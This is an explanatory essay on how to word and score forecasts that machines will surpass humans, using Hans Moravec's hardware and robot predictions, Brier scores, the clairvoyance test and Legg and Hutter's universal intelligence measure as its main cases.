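# Making predictions that machines will surpass humans testable

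## What makes a prediction about machines and people testable?

A claim of superiority is a statement that machines do or will outperform people, whether or not the speaker says at what. "Machines will surpass humans" is an example that names no task. Such claims are about as old as computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec made several in his books of 1988 and 1999. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) counted twelve major surveys of opinion about the future of AI since 2006. They thought most past forecasts had not been very effective, and they suspected that the choice of what to forecast was to blame. Forecasters had mostly tried to predict machine intelligence in general or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and nobody has a metric for progress towards either. HLMI is the survey term for machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply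 than human workers.

A prediction is testable if people can later agree on whether it came true, even if they hoped for opposite results. It doesn't have to be right, or even sensible. For example, a forecast that a robot will win the men's singles at Wimbledon next July is testable.

### The blanks in the sentence

"Machines will surpass humans" leaves at least seven details unspecified. The right-hand column below gives example details for one narrow skill, transcribing speech.

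| Blank | What the bare sentence leaves open | One way to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | One system or several together? On sale or in a laboratory? With a person correcting the output? | Any single speech-recognition product on public sale, with nobody correcting it |
| People | An average adult, a professional, the best in the world, a team? | Professional transcribers, each working alone and free to replay the recording |
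| Domain | Which tasks or abilities? | A named collection of phone calls, meetings and interviews in English |
| Metric | Accuracy, speed, cost, reliability? | The percentage of words transcribed wrongly |
| Threshold | How large a lead, over how much of the domain? | A lower percentage than the transcribers' average on each of the three kinds of recording |
| Date | By when? | 31 December 2027 |
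| Judge | Who rules, and on what evidence? | Three people, chosen before anyone forecasts, ruling on published results |

The domain is the set of tasks or abilities on which someone compares machines and people. The metric is the quantity compared, and the threshold is how large a lead, over how much of the domain, counts as surpassing. The second row needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group under stated conditions. Describing the transcribers is not enough, because someone has to test them and count their mistakes to get a baseline.

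A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, gives a prediction its domain and metric but may not include a comparison with people. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of candidate questions for forecasters, includes one on whether progress on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, will stall for at least four years before the best accuracy on the interview-level problems reaches 30%, counting one attempt per problem. The question specifies a domain, metric, threshold and period, but a model that reached 30% could be worse than every working programmer or better than all of them. The answer therefore can't help test a claim that machines surpass programmers until someone gives programmers the same problems.

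Predictions about chess are relatively easy to make testable because people and programs can be rated on the same scale. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, published in 1995, plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards and extended the trend until it reached the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May of that year, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues count the forecast as correct. Even in chess, though, the threshold can be ambiguous, because a player can win a short match against someone with a higher rating.

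A tidy-looking threshold can also distort a forecast. *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database*, a post that introduced 76 questions about AI progress, gives the example of the date when machines could do 100% of jobs at close to the median employee's standard and for less than 10,000 times the cost. That date might be much later than the date for 99.999% of jobs, because a few unusual jobs, such as underwater basket weaving (the post's example), could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons.

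### Ambiguity and underspecification

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. They can have two faults that are easy to confuse but need different fixes.

A prediction is ambiguous when one of its terms has several meanings, so that two honest readers can take the same words for different predictions. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with broadly human-level ability. One person who says "AGI by 2030" may mean a program that passes the exams people pass, while another may mean a machine that could hold down any job, and the first prediction could come true years before the second. Predictions that use numbers can also be ambiguous. The APPS question defines a stall as less than 2% improvement in the best score over four years. If the best score rises from 20% of problems solved to 21% in that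 time, progress has stalled if the 2% refers to percentage points, because the score rose by only one point, but not if it refers to improvement relative to the old score, which was 5%.

A prediction is underspecified when it has no rule for a case that arises, even if every word in it is clear. The same post on question writing gives the example of a question that resolves "yes" if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercially available speech recognition has a lower error rate than people. In the example, an article then finds that the software does better in human-resources meetings and worse in most other settings. Readers may agree on what an error rate is and still not know how to resolve the question, because it doesn't specify how many kinds of speech the software must do better on.

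To avoid ambiguity, forecasters need to agree on definitions before they make predictions. Lagerros and Goldhaber created a public dictionary of AI terms for this purpose through their company, Parallel. Under Parallel's *Guidelines*, each entry should include a definition, examples and non-examples, and forecasters tag each prediction with the version of the dictionary that applies to it. One sample prediction is about a "superhuman" StarCraft agent trained by 2025 on less than $10,000 of publicly available computing power. If a forecaster leaves out the version number, the latest stable definitions apply, so the meaning of "superhuman" could change after the prediction is made.

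Definitions don't cover cases that nobody anticipated, so question writers add fallback routes and often a judge. One question in the database of 76 concerned a neural network scoring at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It could resolve "yes" on a credible report of that score on a 2019 test suite from the company DeepMind. Failing that, a council of experts could rule with 95% confidence either that a competent laboratory could build such a model or that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, only administrators resolve questions, and they reject most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle, according to its *Question Writing*.

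Both faults get worse the longer a forecast runs. Juan Gil points out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that a question that relies on a particular news outlet has no answer if the outlet closes, and that an organisation that still exists may have changed its methods by the time anyone consults it. This is a nuisance for a forecast about next year, but over forty years some part of a forecast's wording is almost certain to go out of date.

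### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who turn experts' judgement into probabilities to help organisations choose under uncertainty, have a quick way of finding such gaps. They imagine putting the question to a clairvoyant who knows every future fact. The question passes only if she can answer it without first asking what they meant.

The clairvoyance test seems to date from November 1972, in the conference version of Spetzler and Staël von Holstein's paper on interviewing experts, *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975). A quantity passes if a clairvoyant could give its value as a single number without requesting clarification. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) includes the "clairvoyance test" under that name in its glossary, with an example. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to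 know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange and whether the price was for buying or selling. The replacement is the price of a lot of 10,000 bushels of wheat on the Chicago Commodity Exchange at the close of trading on 30 June 1980. This is far better, but it still omits the kind of wheat, which is on the manual's own list of missing details.

The decision analyst Ronald Howard called the same device the clarity test, and Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, valued it for making sure that people know what they are talking about, whatever they then say about it. In his later teaching, the clairvoyant had perfect knowledge of all events and measurable quantities, past, present and future, but no judgment. Her lack of judgment matters for claims about machines. She knows the error rate of every transcription program in 2040 and the wages of every transcriber, but she cannot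 say whether the software is "as intelligent as" the transcriber until somebody names the measurement that decides it. To say whether machines will have surpassed humans by 2040, she would need answers to every question in the table except the one about the date.

A question can pass the test and still be vague. A clairvoyant could answer "Will this council of experts rule that machines have surpassed humans by 2040?" because the ruling is itself a future event that she can look up. But the council would still have to decide what "surpassed" means.

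### Why a score needs a settled outcome

Suppose the wording is good enough, and a forecaster gives the event a probability *p*. When the time comes, write *o* = 1 if the event happened and *o* = 0 if it did not. The Brier score for the forecast is

$$(p - o)^2$$

Low scores are good: 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 the worst possible. A forecaster who said 80% gets

$$(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$$

if the event happens, and

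$$(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$$

if it does not.

Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for weather forecasters. His version of the score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure (to 0.08 and 1.28 in the example) and makes the worst possible score 2. He then averaged the scores over a series of forecasts. Ten actual rain forecasts averaged 0.19. It rained on three of those ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only that rate and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

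Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or to play the system. Squaring the error achieves this. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and announces *p*, the score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when *p* = *q*, so her best policy is to announce what she believes. More obvious rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers one that awards the forecaster whatever probability she gave to the correct outcome, with high scores now being good. Someone who believes 80% and says so can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she pretends to be certain she can expect 0.80.

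Either rule needs both a prediction and an outcome, and an underspecified question may never produce an outcome. Suppose the speech software makes fewer errors than people in meetings but more on phone calls. Half the observers conclude that it has surpassed people (*o* = 1), and half conclude that it has not (*o* = 0). The first group scores the 80% forecast at 0.04 and the second at 0.64. Averaging the two scores gives 0.34, while putting *o* = 0.5 into the formula gives 0.09. Without an agreed outcome, the forecaster has no score.

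A judge can settle the dispute by declaring an *o*, but if forecasters expect the dispute, *p* becomes their probability that the judge will say "yes". Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the software will surpass people in the sense she has in mind. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the judge will say "yes" if it does, and no chance if it does not. Her forecast should then be 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Someone who sees only the 60% can't tell how much of her doubt is about the software and how much is about the judge.

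### Dates, and what "two years away" means

A claim without a date can never be proved false. If someone says that machines will one day surpass humans, the claim remains possible however many years pass without it happening, so *o* can become 1 but never 0. A forecaster who made only such claims could put 100% on all of them and never receive a bad score.

A prediction that gives a single date can still be ambiguous. "Two years away" could be the most likely date (the mode), the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities (the mean), or the median, which Staël von Holstein and Matheson define as the value where the cumulative probability is 0.5. These can differ widely. For example, a forecaster might give the event a 10% chance of arriving in the first year, 20% in the second, 15% in the third and 10% in the fourth, then 5% in each of the next five years, with the last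 20% in year twenty. Her most likely year is the second, her median is the fourth, and her mean is 7.1 years. She could say "two years", "four years" or "seven years" without changing her forecast. If she thinks the event might never happen, she has no finite mean, but she still has a median as long as the chance of it never happening is below half.

Whether a predicted date is the median or the most likely year affects how much a miss should count. If the event hasn't happened after two years, a speaker who meant the median had given it a 50% chance by then and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster in the example, who meant the most likely year, had given it a 30% chance, so she already thought it probably wouldn't happen within two years, and she scores 0.09.

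A predicted year can mean the forecaster's single most likely year or their median. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems take over AI research and progress runs away. By the time it appeared, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. In January 2026, a colleague charted Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts over the years in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Where an old statement gave only a year, the colleague assumed that Kokotajlo had meant a median halfway through that year.

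## What did Moravec predict, and how much of it can be checked?

Hans Moravec nearly always gave dates for his predictions. What he expected to happen by then is harder to tell, because he forecast both how much computing a given sum of money would buy and what machines would be able to do with it, and he often switched between the two within a page.

Moravec came to the subject as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, when he worked on the Stanford Cart, a robot made of a metal plate on bicycle wheels with a camera on top. The cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while its computer processed an image, then rolled forward a metre and stopped again, according to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him. The computer executed about a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. His supervisor, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial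 intelligence", thought such machines were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only the theory was missing. Moravec thought they were too slow by a factor of millions.

### From a retina to a brain

To put a number on the shortfall, Moravec began with the retina, because neuroscientists understood its wiring unusually well and he had written programs that did some of the same work. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from 1999, set out the steps. One thin layer of the retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about 10 times a second in each. A well-written program needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. So the layer does the work of

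$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The layer weighs about 0.02 grams and the whole brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram, it needs

$$75{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS} = 75 \text{ million MIPS}$$

Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. By his estimate, a typical 1999 personal computer was about a million times too slow.

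The weak point is the step from retina to brain, because edge detection may be a poor guide to how much computation memory or language needs. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) himself called this step a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second (10 teraops), a tenth of his 1999 figure. Both estimates started from the same figure for the retina but scaled it up differently. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he had first scaled by the number of neurons, which implies that the brain is equivalent to about 10,000 retinas, and later by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In 1974, he had counted switching operations instead and got 1 trillion.

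A tenfold difference in the estimate of the brain's computing power hardly changes the forecast date. Moravec reported that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during them and every year in the 1990s. Making up a tenfold shortfall takes 3.3 doublings, so the higher estimate delays the date by three to seven years. Even a thousandfold error would delay it by only 10 to 20. Because the date is fairly insensitive to errors in the estimate, a date that turns out right is weak evidence that the estimate was good.

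Moravec was also more cautious than his own figures implied. In 1999 he allowed 30 or 40 years "at the present pace" to close the millionfold gap. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which would take about 20 years at the rate he gave for the 1990s, one doubling a year.

### Forecasts of hardware and forecasts of ability

For *Mind Children*, Moravec plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since clerks calculated with pen and paper, and he extended the trend. He wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. This hardware forecast has a quantity, a price and a date, and someone who believes that computers will never think could still accept it.

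The book also contains forecasts about ability. According to its blurb, which Synapse Social reproduces, Moravec believed that machines would reach "human equivalence" within forty years (by 2028, counting from 1988), in perceiving and interacting with the world as well as in reasoning. He expected a robot half a century later (2038) to reason "astonishingly better" than a person, but to perceive and move only about as well. He also expected machines to become as complex as people "within the next century" (by 2088), in a line that organism.earth quotes.

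In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave a later, more detailed schedule, with a decade for each of four generations of general-purpose robots. Robots of 2000–2010 would follow fixed programs, those of 2010–2020 would learn from reward and punishment, those of 2020–2030 would rehearse tasks in simulation, and those of 2030–2040 would reason. After 2050, these machines and their successors "could replace human beings in every essential task". According to a record kept by Elon University, he told *Wired* in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

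By 1999 Moravec had matched each generation of robots to an animal and a processing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS): a lizard at 5,000 MIPS, a mouse at 100,000, a monkey at 5 million and a human at 100 million. He expected lizard-level robots by 2010 and a machine with a person's intellectual capabilities by 2040. He was "sure" that human-level robots, once properly educated, would "outperform us in any conceivable area of endeavor, intellectual or physical".

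In *Interview with Hans Moravec*, Carlo Bertocchini (1998) pointed out that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that human-level robots were forty years away and was still predicting forty years, and asked whether this would turn out like fusion power. Moravec answered by separating his forecast for computing power from his forecast for robots. He had moved the date for enough computing power for practical human-level AI from 2030 in his first book to about 2025 in his second. The robots would probably still take another forty years if the work were left to him, because he allowed ten years for each generation, though "vigorous young developers" might need fewer than thirty. On his slower estimate, the robots would arrive about 13 years after the hardware.

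### Did he say 2010, 2028 or later?

Readers who don't separate the two kinds of forecast get very different dates from the same book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) published an imaginary dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Moravec, speaking in 1988, projects "strong AI" for about 2010. Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed this. One traced the date to the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, thought Yudkowsky had misread it, and took Moravec to expect AI with transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Another pointed to the words "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68, which give 2028, and argued that Moravec meant intelligent machines there, not just the hardware for them. A third skimmed the book and found a forecast that a personal computer would match the brain's computing power in 40 years, and a suggestion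 that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50.

The phrase "every important way" is that reader's summary, and it overstates what Moravec wrote. The passage describes a robot of half a century later that reasons far better than people but only equals them in perception and movement.

Moravec's book implies "strong AI by 2010" only if human-level intelligence arrives as soon as any computer is as fast as a brain. Moravec gave reasons to doubt that. He thought AI researchers were held back by the computers they could get, usually something like a personal computer. In his 2003 article, he explained that a supercomputer would have been pointless for a mobile robot because it could at best replace a human driver, worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. If the machine that matters costs $1,000 rather than $10 million, the trend line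 gives 2030 instead of 2010. His chart labeled both machines, so it does not show which one he had in mind for the arrival of AI.

A machine that executes as many operations per second as a brain matches the brain's hardware, but it also needs the right program or training to do what a person can do. The British roboticist Alan Winfield made this objection in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). Expecting human-level robots from computing power alone, he wrote, is like thinking that all you need to build a cathedral is a lot of marble.

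Moravec knew that his prediction depended on software too. In 1991 he wrote that roboticists would add abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order in which animals evolved them, as faster computers made room for them. That is a reasonable research plan, but we can't use the price of computing to predict how long it should take.

### Which forecasts an observer can check

The table sorts his main statements by how much an observer would have to add before ruling on them.

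| | Forecast (year made) | Due | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | A $10 million supercomputer reaches 10 teraops (1988) | Before 2010 | A test result and a price |
| | A $1,000 personal computer reaches 10 teraops (1988) | By 2030 | The same, plus a rule about inflation |
| | Robots as big as people vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage (1999) | By 2010 | One such robot at work |
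| | Mobile robots find their own way around a workplace for six months without a serious mistake (1999) | By about 2009 | Maintenance records |
| **Partly checkable** | A robot reasons astonishingly better than a person, and perceives and moves about as well (1988) | About 2038 | Tests of each ability, a human baseline, and a meaning for "astonishingly" |
| | No job remains that people do better than robots (1995) | By 2040 | A list of jobs and a standard for each |
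| **Open** | Machines reach human equivalence (1988) | About 2028 | Agreement on what has to be equivalent |
| | Robots outperform people in any conceivable area (1999) | Before 2050 | A finite list of areas, and a choice of people |

The supercomputer forecast came true years early. Moravec reported that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured the combined system at over 10 teraops.

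The personal computer also seems to have arrived early. The essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, called this forecast "remarkably accurate", although he gave no measurements and listed two language models as co-authors of the questions. A more concrete example is Microsoft's Xbox Series X, a games console that went on sale for $499 in November 2020 with a graphics chip rated at 12 teraops. The chip reaches that rate only on calculations it can run side by side, and Moravec didn't say whether to count those or ordinary instructions run one after another, which would give a much lower figure.

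Moravec's own accounts of his hardware forecasts also differ slightly. In his 1988 book he predicted the $1,000 machine by 2030, but in 2004 he remembered predicting a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. In 1999 he set a harder target of 100 trillion instructions per second for $1,000. He dated it to about 2025 in the interview with Bertocchini and to about 2030 in his 2004 account. If no such machine is on sale in 2026, the forecast is late if the date was 2025 but has four years left if it was 2030.

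The forecast about chores failed. By 2003 Moravec had moved the robot that could do "almost any simple chore" from 2010 to 2020 and doubled the computing power it would need. According to 虎嗅网, he said in the 2026 interview that his current robot vacuum cleaner, the latest of several in his house, was the first to meet his hopes from the 1980s. It does one of the four chores and is much smaller than a person. In 1999 he also described a smaller machine, and that description was more accurate. It was a vacuum cleaner low enough to fit under furniture that learns its way around a home and returns to a dock to recharge and empty itself. This describes models now on sale fairly well, but he didn't say when such a machine would arrive.

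Moravec's chores forecast failed, but how badly depends on how sure he was. Near the start of the 1999 article he wrote "By 2010 we will see" such robots, but later he wrote "Perhaps by 2010". The forecast's Brier score is 1, the worst possible, if the first phrase means 100%, and 0.25 if "perhaps" means 50%. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell which score is right.

The six-month standard came from customers. They routinely rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in corners, wandered off, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs, but they would forgive a fault after six months. By 1999, robots on fixed routes had already run for years without fault, while self-navigating robots could manage office corridors for days before getting lost. Moravec thought reliable self-navigating robots were "less than a decade away", and he used the same words four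 years later. By then, he wrote, robots with laser scanners seemed to travel reliably, while those using sonar still fell far short of six months. He had just co-founded a company, Seegrid, to build self-navigating carts. The service records of a fleet like Seegrid's would show when its vehicles first met the standard.

### His own condition for being wrong

Moravec also described what would prove his central assumption false. In the 1999 article he assumed that enough computing power would eventually lead to human-level abilities. If that was wrong, he wrote, people would one day find particular human or animal skills that robots still lacked after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain.

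Few forecasters volunteer a condition like this. It is useful because it separates hardware from ability, so once a robot has the hardware, we can check which skills it still lacks. But he didn't say how long robots must lack a skill before it counts. The condition also depends on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If a robot with 100 million MIPS can't fold a shirt, someone who shares his view can reply that the brain must need more than that. He had honest reasons for raising the estimate tenfold twice between 1974 and 1999, but anyone who wants to use his test has to settle on a number first.

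Since Moravec wrote, it has also become less clear what "enough computing power" means. He counted the operations a brain performs while it is working. Developers of current AI systems use enormous amounts of computing to train a system so that it needs little to run, a point taken from a question that Gwern credits to the language model GPT-5.5 Pro. The phrase could refer to the computing needed for training or for running, and the two amounts can be very far apart.

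### What "on track" could mean in 2026

Moravec stopped publishing and speaking a few years after his second book. In July 2026, *New York* magazine ran a profile of him by Dan Kagan-Kans. When asked whether his 1988 prediction still held, Moravec said things were more or less on track and it wouldn't take very long, according to the news site Infobae.

If Moravec meant the price of computing, the evidence supports him. If he meant human equivalence by 2028, the deadline was about two years away when the profile appeared, and people who disagree about whether AI systems have already reached it would first have to agree on a test. He can't have meant the robots of the 1999 schedule, since the first generation is well over a decade late. The phrase "not very long" gives no date to check.

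Moravec did admit to one large mistake, which was expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. In 1991 he had listed neural networks, programs that learn from data through layers of simple connected units, among the fads that produce showcase demonstrations and then stall on real problems. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on them down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Systems such as ChatGPT are neural networks, and Moravec told Kagan-Kans how surprised he was that systems based on Hinton's ideas had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human.

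Moravec was right that AI needed far more computing power and wrong about what would turn that power into ability. According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans concluded that the prediction had turned out to be right, even though Moravec's method was crude, his figure for the brain was doubtful, and computing power had grown unevenly since 1988. Moravec himself put this down to luck. Kagan-Kans's verdict is fair for hardware, but it came too early to settle human equivalence, because the deadline was still two years away.

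### How other forecasters worded it

Thirty years before Moravec, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made more specific predictions than he did. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics would value. The chess prediction had indisputably failed by 1968, because anyone could check who the champion was. Checking the theorem prediction requires someone to judge whether a theorem is "important". Playboy's *The Mind of A New Machine* (1984) recalled a similar forecast from 1957 among the excesses that AI researchers had spent years living down.

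In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This is as broad as any of Moravec's predictions, but it failed as clearly as the chess prediction, since in 1985 anyone could name a job that no machine could do. Once the deadline for such a broad claim has passed, one exception is enough to refute it. Confirming Simon's prediction would have meant checking every kind of work, and the same is true of Moravec's statement about jobs in 2040.

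In 1964, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted by jefftk, 2026, in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century. The comparison group is clear, because "however clever" means that the machine must beat the best person at each activity. Good considered only intellectual work, whereas Moravec included physical work. He did not define "far" or give a metric. He used the definition mainly to argue that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that this would set off an "intelligence explosion".

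In early 2014, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave an interview to the *Observer*, headlines announced that robots would outsmart their makers in 2029, the year he had chosen. He had also bet on 2029, on much more exact terms, against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Winfield replied to the headlines in an article for Robohub. He asked what "as smart as humans" meant, since people have several kinds of intelligence, including emotional and social ones, rather than more or less of a single thing. He also asked which humans were meant, presumably adults rather than newborn babies, and probably well-educated ones. He thought such a robot would need whole new theories, a body and mind designed together, and time to develop as a child does.

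These are good questions, but Winfield was still "confident" that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2029. His denial has the same gaps as Kurzweil's claim, and neither can be checked until someone says what would make Kurzweil right. Winfield's claim that robots lacked the ability to learn something, generalise it and apply it to a completely different problem is easier to check because it names a particular ability.

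Elon Musk went further than any of them in July 2026. He told *The Economist* that AI might match the sum of human intelligence in about five years and would far exceed it by 2036, according to a summary by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. RTVI asked two commentators about the claim. Sergei Karelov, who writes about AI, said that no formal assessment was possible, although he thought everyone understood the idea that AI would do things nobody on Earth could do, alone or together. Alexei Lukatsky, a security consultant, objected that nobody knows how to calculate the sum of human intelligence and suggested comparing AI with almost any individual person instead.

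It isn't obvious that intelligence adds up across people. A thousand average chess players voting on moves are not a thousand times as strong as one. Moravec's units do allow a total for computing power, since eight billion brains at 100 trillion instructions per second each make 8 × 10²³ instructions per second. But that would only be a target for hardware, and a computer that reached it might still be unable to do any particular thing that people do.

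Musk made a narrower claim in the same interview, that AI already writes code better than at least 90% of professional software engineers. The claim covers a specific domain and group of people, so someone could test it by giving a sample of engineers and an AI system the same programming work, once people agreed on which work to use and how to mark it.

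## Surpass people at what?

Even if Musk is right about programmers, we can infer little from that about how machines compare with nurses or plumbers. Moravec gave a reason in 1988, when he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. AI researchers call this observation Moravec's paradox.

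Moravec expected perception and movement to be harder to copy than abstract thought, even though people perceive and move without effort. His explanation was that natural selection has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, but perhaps less than 100,000 to work on abstract thought. Many early AI researchers had instead expected vision and common sense to follow soon, because their programs could already solve algebra problems and play checkers. Inferring from skills that people find hard to ones they find easy works fairly well for people, since anyone who plays excellent chess can also tell a cup from a chair.

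The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can predict which problems will be hard for AI. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on. He may be right, because people usually pick the examples by hand. But forecasters need only the weaker claim that a machine's lead in one domain is poor evidence of a lead in another. The domain of a prediction can be one task, a fixed list of tasks, a sample from a described population of tasks, a set of human abilities, or every possible environment.

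### One task, a list or a sample

A forecaster who predicts that machines will surpass people at one task, such as chess, makes no claim about other tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help.

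A good score can be misleading even about the task itself. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a Stanford workshop where participants warned that researchers can improve a system's score on one metric without improving what it can do in practice. Systems that did very well on a narrow test often failed when someone slightly altered the examples to cause errors. A careful forecaster would therefore write "transcribes these recordings with fewer errors" rather than "understands speech better".

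A fixed list of tasks tests a wider range of abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) says that failing some of these tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but that passing all five might not be enough to show that it is. If developers train a system for the tasks on a published list, its score will overstate its ability at similar tasks.

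Sampling deals with both problems if the forecaster describes the population of tasks in advance and nobody sees the sample before the test. For example, a library could record every question that visitors ask in a year, draw 400 at random, and have a machine and a librarian answer each one. If judges who don't know which answer is which prefer the machine's answer on 240 questions (60%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points), the machine is very probably better at most questions of this kind. The same method would work for tasks that people are paid to do.

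A sample can't show that the machine is better at every question. Even if it did better on all 400 sampled questions, it could be worse at up to about 0.75% of the questions in the full record, at the 95% confidence level. Common questions also dominate a random sample, so a machine could do well overall and fail at the rare ones that matter most. And over a long forecast the population of questions changes, because visitors in 2040 won't ask what visitors ask today.

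### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that covers far more than a single task. They defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then used the widest range of environments they could handle mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. A cleverer agent also checks whether the coins are biased and changes its guess if they are.

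The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a *K* of 10 gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a *K* of 20 gets about one millionth.

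In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter explained that they needed unequal weights because nobody can spread weight evenly over infinitely many environments. They gave simple environments more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

Which of two agents does better can depend on how long they are tested. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. The limit on total reward settles how much early success counts, because each environment has to divide a finite reward among its rounds. Anyone who compares a machine with people has to make a similar choice about how long each side gets to learn the task.

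Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggested replacing *K* with a computable measure, possibly one devised by Leonid Levin. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness acknowledged that the original was only a theoretical definition and proposed an approximation for testing real programs.

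The formula contains no human baseline. Its scale runs from very simple agents up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build because it would need unlimited computing power. A person would score in between. "Machines surpass humans" would then mean that a machine scored higher than a person, but the higher score might not reflect ability at anything people care about. The shortest program that simulates one day in a hospital might be millions of bits long, so that day would count for almost nothing in the sum.

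The result also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure *K*. Changing the machine changes each *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but a few bits can reverse a comparison. Suppose a computer earns 0.8 in game A and 0.2 in game B, and a person earns the reverse. If A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 12, A counts four times as much and the computer scores higher. On a reference machine where A takes 12 bits and B takes 10, the person scores higher. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), repeated Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the machine by a rule, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but it gives no reason to think that the chosen machine's weights match what people mean by intelligence.

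### Levels of AGI

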